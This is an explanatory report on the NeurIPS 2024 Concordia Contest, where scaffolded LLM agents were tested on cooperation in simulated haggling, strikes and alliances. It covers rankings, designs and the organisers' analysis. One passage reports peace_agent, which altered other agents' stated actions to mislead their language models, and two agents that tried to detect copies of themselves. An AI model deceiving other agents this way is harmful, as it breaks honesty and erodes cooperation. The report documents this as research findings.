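# The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest: results, winning agents and the organisers' analysis of how well they generalised

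## How the contest tested cooperation

The Concordia Contest was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to build AI agents that cooperate with strangers in simulated social situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, ran it with colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. Entrants wrote code around a language model that the organisers chose, rather than training their own. The organisers then cast each team's agent as a character in text-based stories about haggling merchants, underpaid workers and threatened villages. The characters' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which researchers call a mixed-motive situation.

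*Concordia Contest 2024*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for entrants, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and partners. In the conference abstract, NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers said they expected people to increasingly use personalised language-model agents, and thought it would soon matter a great deal how well those agents cooperate with other people and machines. Looking back in March 2025, the Foundation wrote in *Concordia Contest* that its primary goal was to build a community of researchers on the subject, and its secondary goal was to study which agent designs cooperate best. The contest's predecessor was the 2023 Melting Pot contest, in which teams built reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) to cooperate with unfamiliar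 players in small pixel-based worlds (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*).

The organisers and many of the contestants published a joint analysis at NeurIPS a year later, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025). According to this paper, the development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, somewhat longer than the Foundation had planned, and final submissions were due on 19 November. In the evaluation phase, the organisers first ranked all submissions on situations the teams had not seen, then made the leading agents play one another. The winners learned the result on 15 December, at the session listed as Smith's *Winner Announcement*.

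### One step of a game

Concordia, the software behind the contest, is Google DeepMind's open-source library for simulations in which observations, actions and events are all strings of English. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, modelled it on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games each player says what a character tries to do, and a storyteller called the game master decides what comes of it. Concordia has a game master too, built from a language model and ordinary program code. One step goes roughly like this:

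1. The game master sends an agent an observation, a few sentences on what its character can see or hear.
2. The agent's code, its scaffold, stores the observation in a long-term memory. Small modules called components then look up relevant memories, and each produces a short statement about one thing, such as the character's plan or finances.
3. The scaffold joins these statements into a prompt and asks the language model what the character does next.
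4. The model's reply is the stated action, for example "Alex makes breakfast".
5. The game master rules on the attempt and writes an event statement recording what actually happened. It also updates any quantities the simulation tracks. If money is one of them, it can stop a character from paying more than the character has.
6. The game master sends new observations to the characters who would have noticed the event, and the loop starts again.

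In the contest a further language model, the reward model, turned the outcomes of the game master's rulings into a number for each agent.

The difference between the stated action and the event statement matters for a test of cooperation. An agent can state that it persuades the boss to raise wages, but this counts only as an attempt. Whoever sets up the simulation decides how freely the game master improvises. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from letting the model invent outcomes to holding it close to hard-coded rules, and gives the contest as an example of a use where a fair and repeatable test matters more than a good story. The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the software, while *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (United Nations University, 2026) reports results from the later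 version 2.4.0.

### What the teams wrote, and what the organisers fixed

Smith and colleagues write an agent as

π = LLM(f(o))

Here o is the observation, f is the scaffold, LLM is the language model, and π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. The model returns a probability distribution over possible replies, so an agent may respond differently to the same observation. Teams supplied only f. The formula is slightly simplified, because a scaffold could call the model several times before acting, for example once to guess what another character wants and again to choose a reply based on that guess. It could also keep records between turns, do arithmetic in ordinary code, or rule out certain actions.

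Teams could start from a simple pattern based on three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen had suggested that people act as if answering these questions, and Vezhnevets, Agapiou and their co-authors borrowed the idea. The contest's starter notebook was named after the questions.

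Every team had to use the same LLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The organisers had compared it with Llama and Mistral models and found that it performed best for its cost. They allowed only one model so that richer teams could not buy an advantage, teams without much money could still enter, and any difference between two agents' scores would come from their scaffolds rather than the underlying models.

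The organisers capped the number of model calls per step for similar reasons. Calling the model fifty times before each move is close to using a bigger model, and under the contest rules agents were to stay in one "weight category". The cap also limited the time and cost of evaluation. During evaluation, agents had to run on their own, without plug-ins or outside databases.

### Five situations

The contest used five types of situation, which the organisers call substrates. Each substrate has its own rules and payoffs, and the organisers could vary its time, place and number of players.

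In Reality Show, contestants on a programme play a series of classic mini-games from game theory, talking before they commit to a choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes when nobody does. In Stag Hunt, joint effort brings the largest reward, but anyone who makes the effort alone gets nothing, so a cautious player may settle for a smaller, safe reward.

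In Pub Coordination, friends choose a pub for the evening. Each has a favourite but also wants company. Some pubs close unexpectedly and not everyone hears about it, so players have to share information as well as compromise.

In Haggling, two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds. A deal benefits both sides, but each coin added to the price moves profit from the buyer to the seller, and a merchant who pushes too hard may get no deal.

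In State Formation, raiders threaten two villages, whose elders try to agree on an alliance and on who contributes what to the common defence. The elders also answer to influential villagers at home, so an elder can reach a good agreement with the other village and still fail to carry it out.

Labor Collective Action concerns a strike. The boss has cut wages, a labour organiser is trying to bring the workers out, and each worker decides day by day whether to strike or go to work. Some invented numbers (they are not the contest's) show the problem. Suppose there are five workers. A day's work pays 4 coins and a striker earns nothing. If at least three strike, the boss gives way and every worker gets 6 coins more for that day, including those who stayed at work. One worker's earnings for the day then look like this:

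| Other workers on strike | This worker strikes | This worker works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 6 | 10 |

All five workers earn more if everyone strikes (6 coins each) than if everyone works (4 each). Yet an individual does better by striking in only one row, where that worker's decision determines whether the strike succeeds. A worker who doubts the others stays at work for fear of earning nothing, while one who trusts them is tempted to do the same and collect the raise on top of the day's wage. If three or more workers reason in either way, the strike fails, and those who worked get 4 coins each while any strikers get nothing.

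Talk and repetition can save the strike. The workers can make promises beforehand, and because the substrate runs over several days, they can later hold a broken promise against whoever made it.

### Residents and visitors

A scenario combines a substrate with a background strategy (the behaviour of the co-players the organisers put in) and one of two modes. The submitted agent under test is the focal agent. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent make up the majority and a few background players join them. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority and background players make up the majority. Trivedi and the other Melting Pot organisers had used the same two modes. They argue that both are needed because one person who takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm, while a whole group doing so may ruin it.

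Smith and colleagues wanted the modes to test three properties from evolutionary game theory. Cooperation among the focal agents should resist uncooperative players, stay stable where it can, and change only when a better form of cooperation is available. Resident mode tests resistance when the background players are uncooperative, and stability when they are cooperative. Visitor mode with cooperative background players is meant to test change for the better, since a newcomer with different habits has to notice how the others cooperate and fit in.

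The test of change for the better is the least strict of these. An agent that copied the majority would also pass, and testing it in a cooperative group doesn't show whether it would refuse to adopt a worse custom.

The organisers based the background players on patterns of human behaviour. Some were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some were conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do.

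### What the teams did not know

The organisers describe the contest as taking place behind a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. Each team had to write its agent without knowing which setting the agent would be placed in, who else would be there or which character it would play. Concordia gives every character a life history, with memories, personality traits and a social position, so a scaffold written for one particular character would have been of little use.

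The organisers divided their scenarios the way machine-learning researchers divide data into training and test sets. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios and could submit an agent for scoring once every 24 hours. The organisers kept 14 scenarios hidden for the evaluation. These had new co-players and different times, places and group sizes, but they came from the same five substrates, so a team that had studied the strike scenario knew that another strike might come up. The contest therefore tested whether agents could apply what worked to new co-players and new variations on a known type of dilemma. This is a narrower test than facing an entirely new kind of problem.

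All the co-players in the development scenarios were inclined to cooperate, but some in the hidden scenarios were not, which probably made the evaluation harder. Smith and colleagues included the uncooperative groups to see whether agents could recognise when cooperation would gain them nothing. The organisers had given teams some warning by asking for agents that find and carry out cooperative strategies "while minimizing irrational losses", but had provided no uncooperative co-players to practise against.

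### From cooperation to a score

As an ideal measure, Smith and colleagues propose sorting each substrate's possible strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones beforehand, then scoring the focal agent by the share of players in the game who act cooperatively. This avoids the old problem in welfare economics of comparing one person's gain with another's.

The contest scored each agent's individual return. A reward model used the outcome of the game to score how well the agent had done for itself, by standards specific to that substrate. The organisers defend this measure on the grounds that they designed the situations so that an agent should do well for itself if, and only if, it took the opportunities for mutual gain. Where that holds, a high individual return is evidence of cooperation. The Melting Pot contest had relied on the same idea.

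In the invented strike, the ideal measure and the individual return agree in resident mode but conflict in visitor mode. Resident mode has four copies of the focal agent and one background player who always works. If the copies strike, four players in five are cooperating and each copy earns 6. If the copies work, nobody is cooperating and each earns 4, so striking scores higher on both measures. Visitor mode has a single focal agent among four strikers. If it strikes too, everyone is cooperating and it earns 6. If it works, the share of cooperators drops to four in five but it earns 10, so working scores higher on the individual return and lower on the ideal measure.

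Repetition can bring them back into line if the other players react. Suppose the four strikers stop striking for good after being let down once. The free rider gets 10 coins on the first day and 4 on every day after. An agent that strikes instead gets 6 every day. Their totals are equal after three days, and the striker is ahead from the fourth. If the four are naive altruists who strike regardless, the free rider stays ahead. Smith and colleagues write that defection "typically" lowered an agent's own performance, and they acknowledge that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

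Haggling raises a different problem. Two merchants who close a deal have both cooperated, but the one who got the better price has the higher return. When the co-players will not cooperate at all, a good return mostly reflects an agent's skill at not being exploited. That skill is part of what the organisers wanted to measure, but it differs from the share of players who cooperate. Using individual returns also assumes that the reward model correctly scored each outcome, such as a worker getting a raise or an elder's alliance holding.

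## Tournament results: the winning teams and the full rankings

Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won the contest with an agent called taehun_cgcal. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, but only 25 teams entered an agent in the final evaluation. Cha's lab reports in *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024* that all 878 attempts were made during the development phase.

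| Result | Agent | Team | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | taehun_cgcal | Taehun Cha | Korea University |
| Second place | fluffyagent_v16 | Avinaash Anand K | Independent |
| Third place | hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2 | Hyeonggeun Yun | Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer |
| Honourable mention | super_agent | Sneheel Sarangi, Chetan Talele | Independent |
| Honourable mention | In2AI MegaMind | Aleksey Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev, Ilya Makarov | Coframe |

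One-person teams took all three prize places. The Foundation lists the whole MegaMind team as affiliated with the company Coframe, but Smith and colleagues list only Korshuk there. They list Buyantuev and Makarov at ITMO University, among other institutions.

The Cooperative AI Foundation advertised $10,000 in prizes for the top performers, plus $10,000 in travel grants and $50,000 in computing credits for people from under-resourced and under-represented groups. In the end, contestants received $33,000 in computing support, which Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship made possible. A preparatory hackathon in September 2024 had a separate prize pool of $2,000, according to *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a notice from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. The contest rules required every team in the evaluation phase to show the organisers its source code privately, and the organisers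 could withhold a prize from a team that would not release the code.

### Elo ratings in the two stages

The Foundation had originally planned to rank agents by their average returns. But the substrates had different randomised settings, so Smith and colleagues considered the raw scores incomparable and used Elo ratings as their main ranking instead. Elo is a rating system from chess. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops points, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise. The difference between two ratings gives a probability of winning:

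P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two agents' ratings. Agents with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and an agent with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. The percentages below assume this usual 400-point scale.

The submissions did not play one another in the first stage, so a "win" there presumably means that one agent scored higher than another in the same scenario. In the final, the leading teams' agents played in the same games (cross-play). The table lists the ratings of all the finalists and of the two submissions that came closest to reaching the final.

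| Agent | First-stage rank (of 26) | First-stage Elo | Final rank (of 6) | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| Cha's agent | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| Yun's agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 1558 | did not play | – |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 1553 | did not play | – |
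| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

The organisers supplied a ready-made agent, called the rational agent, as the baseline. Fifteen of the 25 submissions finished above it in the first stage, but only five had a clear advantage over it in a separate analysis of the scores.

Smith and colleagues write in some places that the top five agents advanced to the final and in others that the top six did. The ratings show that the final consisted of the five best submissions and the rational agent. The sixth-placed submission, larg_best_option_agent, missed the final by four rating points, a gap that gives the higher-rated agent a 51% chance of beating the other. Yun's agent, the last submission to qualify, went on to take third place.

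Most gaps at the top of the first stage were nearly as small. MegaMind led Cha's agent by 24 points, which corresponds to a 53% chance of winning, or about 7.5 wins over the 14 hidden scenarios. Its 111-point lead over the rational agent corresponds to a 65% chance. Only 176 points separated the first and last of the 26 agents, so the weakest would be expected to beat the strongest about once in four tries.

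In the final, Cha's agent rose from fourth to first, while MegaMind, the first-stage leader, finished last and below the baseline. Cha's agent finished 128 points ahead of MegaMind, which gives it a 68% chance of beating MegaMind.

MegaMind's rating fell from 1588 to 1433, but an Elo rating only measures an agent against one pool of opponents. Ratings average 1500 in both stages, and the pool in the final was much stronger, so most finalists had to lose points. Comparing MegaMind with the average of the six finalists is fairer. They averaged about 1556 in the first stage, when MegaMind was 32 points above their average. In the final it was 67 points below their average, while Cha's agent went from 8 points above to 61 above. MegaMind did fall behind Cha's agent, but its drop relative to the finalists' average was smaller than the raw ratings suggest.

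### Treating the scenarios as voters

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise and can be unstable when agents are closely matched. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Gemp and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly different methods recover a known ranking as results come in. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method based on voting theory, did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on real results from agents that play Atari games.

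Smith and colleagues recalculated the contest's rankings with older voting rules. They treated each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. One agent beats another head-to-head if it ranks higher in a majority of scenarios. This avoids comparing the size of scores in a haggling game with the size of those in a strike.

Majority votes between pairs of agents can form a cycle, and the rules differ mainly in how they handle one. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C in four scenarios, B, C, A in three, and C, A, B in two. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so no agent beats both of the others.

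- **Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for every opponent it beats head-to-head and half a point for a tie. In the example all three agents have one point, so they tie.
- **Ranked Pairs** accepts the head-to-head results one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and discards any that would complete a circle. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B, and discards C over A. The ranking is A, B, C.
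- **Iterative Maximal Lotteries** looks for a random choice of agent that no single rival would beat on average. In the example this lottery picks A with probability 5/9, C with 3/9 and B with 1/9. Against A, for instance, the lottery's choice of B loses by three scenarios one time in nine, and its choice of C wins by one scenario three times in nine, so the two cancel out. Every agent with some chance of selection goes into the top tier, and the procedure starts again with the agents that remain. The example has only one tier, which the probabilities order as A, C, B.

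The organisers also tried an experimental method called Evaluation without Aggregation. It treats each of a scenario's several runs as a separate election, decided by Iterative Maximal Lotteries, instead of averaging the runs. An agent whose good average comes from a few excellent runs would probably rank lower under this method.

These are the first-stage ranks under all five methods. An equals sign marks a tie.

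| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | List labelled "Ranked Pairs" | Evaluation without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1= | 4= |
| Cha's agent | 4 | 2= | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Yun's agent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4= |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7= | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 2= | 3 | 6= | 9 |
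| rational agent | 16 | 14= | 15= | 14 | 16= |

Of the top agents, Cha's changes rank the most. It ties for second under Copeland's method, having beaten 23 of its 25 rivals or the equivalent in wins and ties, but comes 13th when the runs are not averaged. The scores from Iterative Maximal Lotteries suggest a circle near the top, in which three agents each beat one of the others and lose to the other. MegaMind is alone in the first tier, and super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and Cha's agent share a tier below it, with what appear to be lottery probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25. Unequal probabilities among three agents arise from such a circle, so their order depends on how a rule deals with it.

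Cha's agent was fourth by Elo, fourth under Iterative Maximal Lotteries and joint second under Copeland's method, although Smith and colleagues write in the organisers' paper that it was never among the top five submissions in the evaluation. They also write that the same three agents were strongest under every ranking method. This is true of the final, but in the first stage only MegaMind was in the top three on all five lists.

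The "Ranked Pairs" list may be mislabelled. Under Copeland's method MegaMind scored 25 out of 25, so it beat every other agent head-to-head. Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place if it uses the same votes, but the list has MegaMind tied with super_agent at 23 points. The list's scores also add up to 325, which is the number of possible pairs among 26 agents and the total that Copeland scores must have. The Ranked Pairs scores for the final look quite different, ranging from 125 to 0 among six agents. The list may instead show Copeland scores calculated from the separate runs, since one passage in the paper says it contains the Evaluation without Aggregation results. If so, the eighth place of Cha's agent is little evidence of how it did under Ranked Pairs, and the first-stage ranking under that rule is unknown.

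The organisers used the first-stage Elo ranking to select the finalists, so the choice of ranking method affected who reached the final as well as their order. Copeland's method would have sent xaurish_v2v_agent to the final instead of super_agent. Iterative Maximal Lotteries would have sent the same agent instead of Yun's, which won third prize. Under the two remaining rankings, Cha's agent, which won the contest, would not have reached the final.

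### Head-to-head results in the final

The final produced a much clearer order. Copeland's method gives Cha's agent 5 points, fluffyagent 4, Yun's agent 3, MegaMind 2, super_agent 1 and the rational agent 0. With six agents, these scores are possible only if each agent beat every agent ranked below it, so there were no cycles.

Ranked Pairs and Iterative Maximal Lotteries produce the same order, as all three rules must when the head-to-head results contain no circles. Ranked Pairs then has no results to discard, and each lottery picks the one agent that beats all those remaining. Smith and colleagues present the agreement as a sign of robustness, but it adds no evidence beyond the head-to-head results. The organisers also calculated a combined Elo rating from both stages, which again puts Cha's agent first, fluffyagent second and Yun's agent third. This is also a weak check, because the rating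 includes the games of the final.

The evidence that Cha won is stronger than the evidence that MegaMind was worse than the baseline. Cha beat all five opponents head-to-head and had the highest Elo rating. MegaMind came sixth by Elo, but it beat both super_agent and the rational agent head-to-head and came fourth under the voting rules. It came fifth on the combined Elo rating, 32 points above the baseline.

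Elo and the head-to-head results can differ in this way because Elo takes account of how often an agent wins, while a head-to-head majority counts the same whether it is narrow or wide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every pair of finalists is compared 20 times. MegaMind wins 11 of 20 against both super_agent and the rational agent, but only 4 of 20 against each of the three prizewinners, for a total of 34 wins in 100. The rational agent wins 9 of 20 against both MegaMind and super_agent and 7 of 20 against each prizewinner. Its total is 39, so it has a better overall record than MegaMind despite losing to it head-to-head. MegaMind's results in the final probably followed a similar pattern, with narrow wins over its two weakest opponents and heavy losses to the rest.

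### Possible reasons for MegaMind's fall

Any explanation of the reversal is conjecture, but the change of partners may have caused it. MegaMind's team had designed it to choose a personality to suit its opponents, and choices that worked with the organisers' characters may have worked badly with competitors' agents. However, all the teams had practised with the organisers' characters, so the change explains the reversal only if it hurt MegaMind more than the others.

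Chance is another possible explanation. Only 26 points separated the five qualifying submissions, and the leader among many closely matched agents has usually had some luck, which may not last into the next round. MegaMind placed high on all five first-stage lists, but all five ranking methods start from the same games, so luck in those games would have helped it on every list.

Luck in the first stage more easily explains a drop to the middle of the finalists than one to the bottom, so the change of partners may also have mattered. The published Elo ratings have no error margins, which makes it hard to judge how far an agent could fall by chance alone. Repeating the final several times with the same six agents would give a better estimate.

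## What the top agents did: designs, game logs and a survey of teams

All the agents ran on the same small language model, so they differed only in their scaffolds. Smith and colleagues include nineteen descriptions of agents by the teams that built them, most a few sentences long. They also say they supplied the agents' code with the paper as a zip file. None of the five prize-winning or commended teams appears to have released its code separately or given a recorded talk about its design. At the conference, Smith had 15 minutes to announce the winners and present the awards. MegaMind's Ilya Makarov had a speaking slot at NeurIPS a year later, but that slot, *Efficient & Unlimited Generalization Track Winner* (2025), was for the MindGames Challenge, which tested social and strategic reasoning across several games, according to *MindGames* (2026).

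### The five leading designs

Cha's winning agent tried to work out what common ground the other characters shared, "while not forgetting personal expected profit". These two aims can support each other, as an invented haggling example shows. A merchant has apples that cost 2 coins each and can ask for 4.5 or 3.5. The higher price yields a profit of 2.5 coins, but the buyer accepts it only one time in five, so the expected profit is 0.5. The lower price yields 1.5 coins and is accepted four times in five, so the expected profit is 1.2. Understanding what the buyer wants can therefore help the merchant earn more on average by asking for less. The two aims will sometimes conflict, and Cha's short description leaves out how the agent then chooses.

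Fluffyagent, the runner-up, first organised its observations into a structured picture of the situation and the other characters. It then asked the language model to reason about this picture as a "trusted advisor", using ideas from game theory and from bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited time and information. Finally, a custom component combined everything into the context from which the model chose an action. An advisor presumably considers what the character would be wise to do, whereas the prompt in the contest's starter notebook was about what a person like this character would do.

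Yun built the third-placed agent on loss aversion, the finding from behavioural economics that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. Yun also writes that the agent took risks when facing losses and played safe when it stood to gain. The scoring rule alone would not produce this behaviour. A certain loss of 5 and an even chance of losing 0 or 10 both have an expected loss of 5, so the rule scores them equally, while a risk-seeker would take the gamble. Any risk-seeking must have come from the prompts or from how the agent assigned the scores.

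Super_agent imitated a rational human thinker. It first considered each character's personality and state of mind (theory of mind). It then decided what to say and do using a fixed risk-averse strategy adapted to the scenario.

MegaMind's team believed that no single strategy suits every interaction. Their agent used the history of the game to pick the "expert" personality best suited to countering its opponents, then chose actions based on both immediate reward and long-term performance. The team called this a mixture of experts. In machine learning, the term usually means a network with separately trained parts, but MegaMind's experts all shared one model, so they were probably different sets of instructions to it.

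### What the lower-ranked agents tried

Many of the leading agents' ideas also appear in lower-ranked agents. These are some of the other designs, with their first-stage ranks. The organisers' baseline, the rational agent, ranked 16th.

| Rank | Agent | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | larg_best_option_agent | Choose actions that reduce or avoid risk and still serve current goals |
| 8 | code_agent | Score actions with a formula written in Python, then add qualitative judgements |
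| 9 | Alepruz | Predict the consequences of actions |
| 10 | Synthetic_tom | Infer the others' goals and beliefs, and the payoffs of the game |
| 14 | GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal | Negotiate well and keep track of reputations |
| 20 | Secret AIgent | Recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them |
| 22 | suCCess | Separate role-playing, perception and reasoning into layers |
| 23 | Sherlock | Change strategy when copies of itself are present |
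| 26 | J7_se7en | Work through questions about emotions, social standing and risk |

The team behind GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal put its agent on GitHub and described it in *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025). The agent retrieves its ten most relevant memories and a summary of the past 24 hours. Other components rate how trustworthy each character has been, check whether anyone is behaving unlike themselves and might be an imposter, list the available options and pick the best one. The team drew on the negotiation techniques of Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, and on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. The agent's rating was only 20 points above the baseline.

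One entry, peace_agent, was openly manipulative. It repeated other agents' stated actions with selective changes to mislead the language models behind them. Its team described the contest as zero-sum, with one player's gain always another's loss, although the organisers had designed every situation to allow mutual gain. No agent of that name appears in the published rankings, so its result is unclear.

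### Recognising copies

Sherlock and Secret AIgent tried to exploit resident mode, in which most of the players are copies of the submitted agent. The organisers had explained the protocol beforehand, so teams knew that their agents would often meet copies of themselves. Smith and colleagues list five contest rules, and none forbids an agent from looking for its copies.

In the invented strike, four of the five workers in resident mode are copies of one agent, and all four earn more if they strike together. An agent that knows this can expect the other three copies to reason as it does, so in effect it chooses for all four and need not fear striking alone. It can't count on this in visitor mode, which is why Sherlock used a different strategy there.

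Neither team explains how its agent identified a copy. The task was probably difficult, because two copies play characters with different life histories and may talk differently. An agent that mistakes a stranger for a copy may also trust someone who then lets it down. Both agents finished below the baseline, though other parts of their designs may have been responsible. Even perfect recognition would have met only part of the contest's aim, because CBMM's call for entries asked for agents that cooperate with one another in groups that also contain strangers.

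### Caution about losses

Several of the leading agents were cautious. Yun's agent minimised expected losses, and super_agent avoided risk, as did larg_best_option_agent, which narrowly missed the final. This caution may have protected them in the hidden scenarios with uncooperative co-players, where a trusting agent could lose heavily.

But caution can also prevent cooperation, as it does in Stag Hunt and the strike, and it did not reliably lead to high scores. The agent dinesh_agent_v8_loss_aversion, which judging by its name shared Yun's idea, finished 18th, one point below the baseline. J7_se7en, whose questions included one on risk, came last.

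Teams also watched the public leaderboard, tried to guess rivals' tactics from their agents' names and changed their own strategies in response, so the designs were not independent. A few teams chose obscure names to make guessing harder. Because the leaderboard swung often, several teams aimed for consistent results over occasional high scores. Several agents near the top may therefore have been cautious because teams imitated one another or reacted to the same swings, as well as because caution worked.

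Running Yun's agent with and without its loss scores, in the same scenarios and with everything else unchanged, would help show whether the scores contributed to its success. Smith and colleagues report no such test, known as an ablation, for any agent, so nobody has shown that a particular design feature caused an agent's success. The teams' own explanations are a poor substitute for ablations. The suCCess team writes that its experiments showed improved cooperation and performance, but its agent came 22nd.

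### A language model reads the game logs

The teams' descriptions cover what they wanted their agents to do. To find out what the agents actually did, Smith and colleagues gave the code and the game logs to a language model, which performed three tasks:

1. It summarised the intended strategy from an agent's code and judged whether the agent's actions in the log followed it.
2. It described the agent's negotiating style in three to five sentences, including how cooperative and adaptable it was and how quickly it made concessions.
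3. It rated the agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, with a short reason for each rating.

The analysis found agents that became distracted from the task, made selfish decisions or lost sight of their goals, and agents whose behaviour in the log did not match the strategy in their code. Teams often reported a similar mismatch between an agent's dialogue and what it then did. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the underlying language model. That is plausible for a model as small as Gemma 2, but they had no runs with a second model for comparison.

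They also report that agents with better trait ratings tended to earn higher returns, but do not give the size of the correlation. If the ratings are sound, this supports the organisers' assumption that cooperation increased returns in their scenarios. But the judge model may have been given the outcome of a game before it rated the players. If so, it may well have rated players who made successful deals as fairer and more consistent, which alone could produce a correlation.

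The reliability of the ratings depends on the judge, which Smith and colleagues do not name. The only model mentioned in their reproducibility checklist is Gemma 2, the contest's own model, so it may have been the judge. They report no check of the judge's verdicts by human readers.

One published example shows why such a check matters. The agent shuqing_bossy, which finished 13th, plays Maeve Parsnipvale, a merchant selling bruised apples to a buyer named Linnea. Maeve says she paid two coins for each apple and offers them at one and a half. Later she calls one coin "a bit low" and proposes one and a quarter. The judge's summary credits her with adaptability, patience and cooperative intent, "culminating in a pragmatic agreement".

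If each apple costs Maeve the two coins she states, she loses half a coin per apple at her first price and three-quarters of a coin at her second. Bruised apples may be worth selling at a loss if nobody else will buy them, and the two coins may be a bluff or something the model made up. But the summary doesn't mention cost or profit, although a merchant's score in Haggling depends on the price. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the cost with the price. Cha's rule about not forgetting expected profit was aimed at this kind of mistake.

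The judge model's summaries were also generous in the other published examples. Ivy Mossheart, another merchant, failed to reach any deal but was described as having "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". Ella, an elder seeking an alliance, received dismissive replies and was praised for staying composed and diplomatic. All three summaries are mainly about manners. An agent can be courteous and flexible throughout a negotiation and still get a bad result, so the summaries are weak evidence of skilful cooperation.

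### The survey of teams

Twenty of the 25 teams answered a survey after the contest. Those that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that had not. Smith and colleagues suggest that exploration improves performance. They do not give the sizes of the two groups, but if all 20 teams answered this question and the five teams that did not respond had typical ranks, the averages imply that only about five teams had not experimented. Those teams may also have had less time, money or interest in the contest, any of which could explain both the lack of experiments and the poor results.

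The survey also asked teams to rate their own skills. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative correlation means teams that rated themselves better at a skill tended to finish higher.

| Self-reported skill | Correlation with final rank |
|---|---|
| Open-source codebases | −0.95 |
| Programming | −0.81 |
| Academic research | −0.32 |
| Machine learning | −0.10 |
| Game theory | +0.20 |
| Working with language models | +0.48 |

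Respondents with more experience with language models tended to get worse results, but the evidence is weak. With 20 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of +0.48 runs from about 0.05 to 0.76. Even if none of the six skills were actually related to rank, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one would show a correlation this strong.

The correlation of −0.95 for open-source experience is suspiciously strong. It would mean that this one self-rating accounted for 90% of the variation in rank, in a contest where closely matched agents often changed places. Perhaps only a handful of teams answered that question. Programming skill may well have helped, since Concordia was hard to learn and its tutorials contained bugs, but some teams may also have rated themselves more highly because they knew they had done well.

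Self-reports are better evidence about the obstacles teams met. Fourteen of the 20 teams felt constrained by a lack of computing power, which limited their testing and their experiments with other models. The other six found their resources adequate. Teams also struggled to reproduce the online evaluation on their own machines. The organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted the baselines teams were using to judge their progress. A team that altered its agent around that time could have mistaken the new model's effect for the effect of its own changes.

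## Where the agents fell short: the score analysis, its limits and later tests

A ranking cannot show whether the winner was any good, because somebody comes first even in a weak field. To judge the agents in absolute terms, Smith and colleagues compared each score with the worst and best results that its scenario allowed:

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A rescaled score of 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The agents did rather poorly in most scenarios, but their average was above 0.5 in several and close to 0.9 in one. The small standard error means that the overall average is fairly precise for these 14 scenarios, but another 14 could have produced quite a different one.

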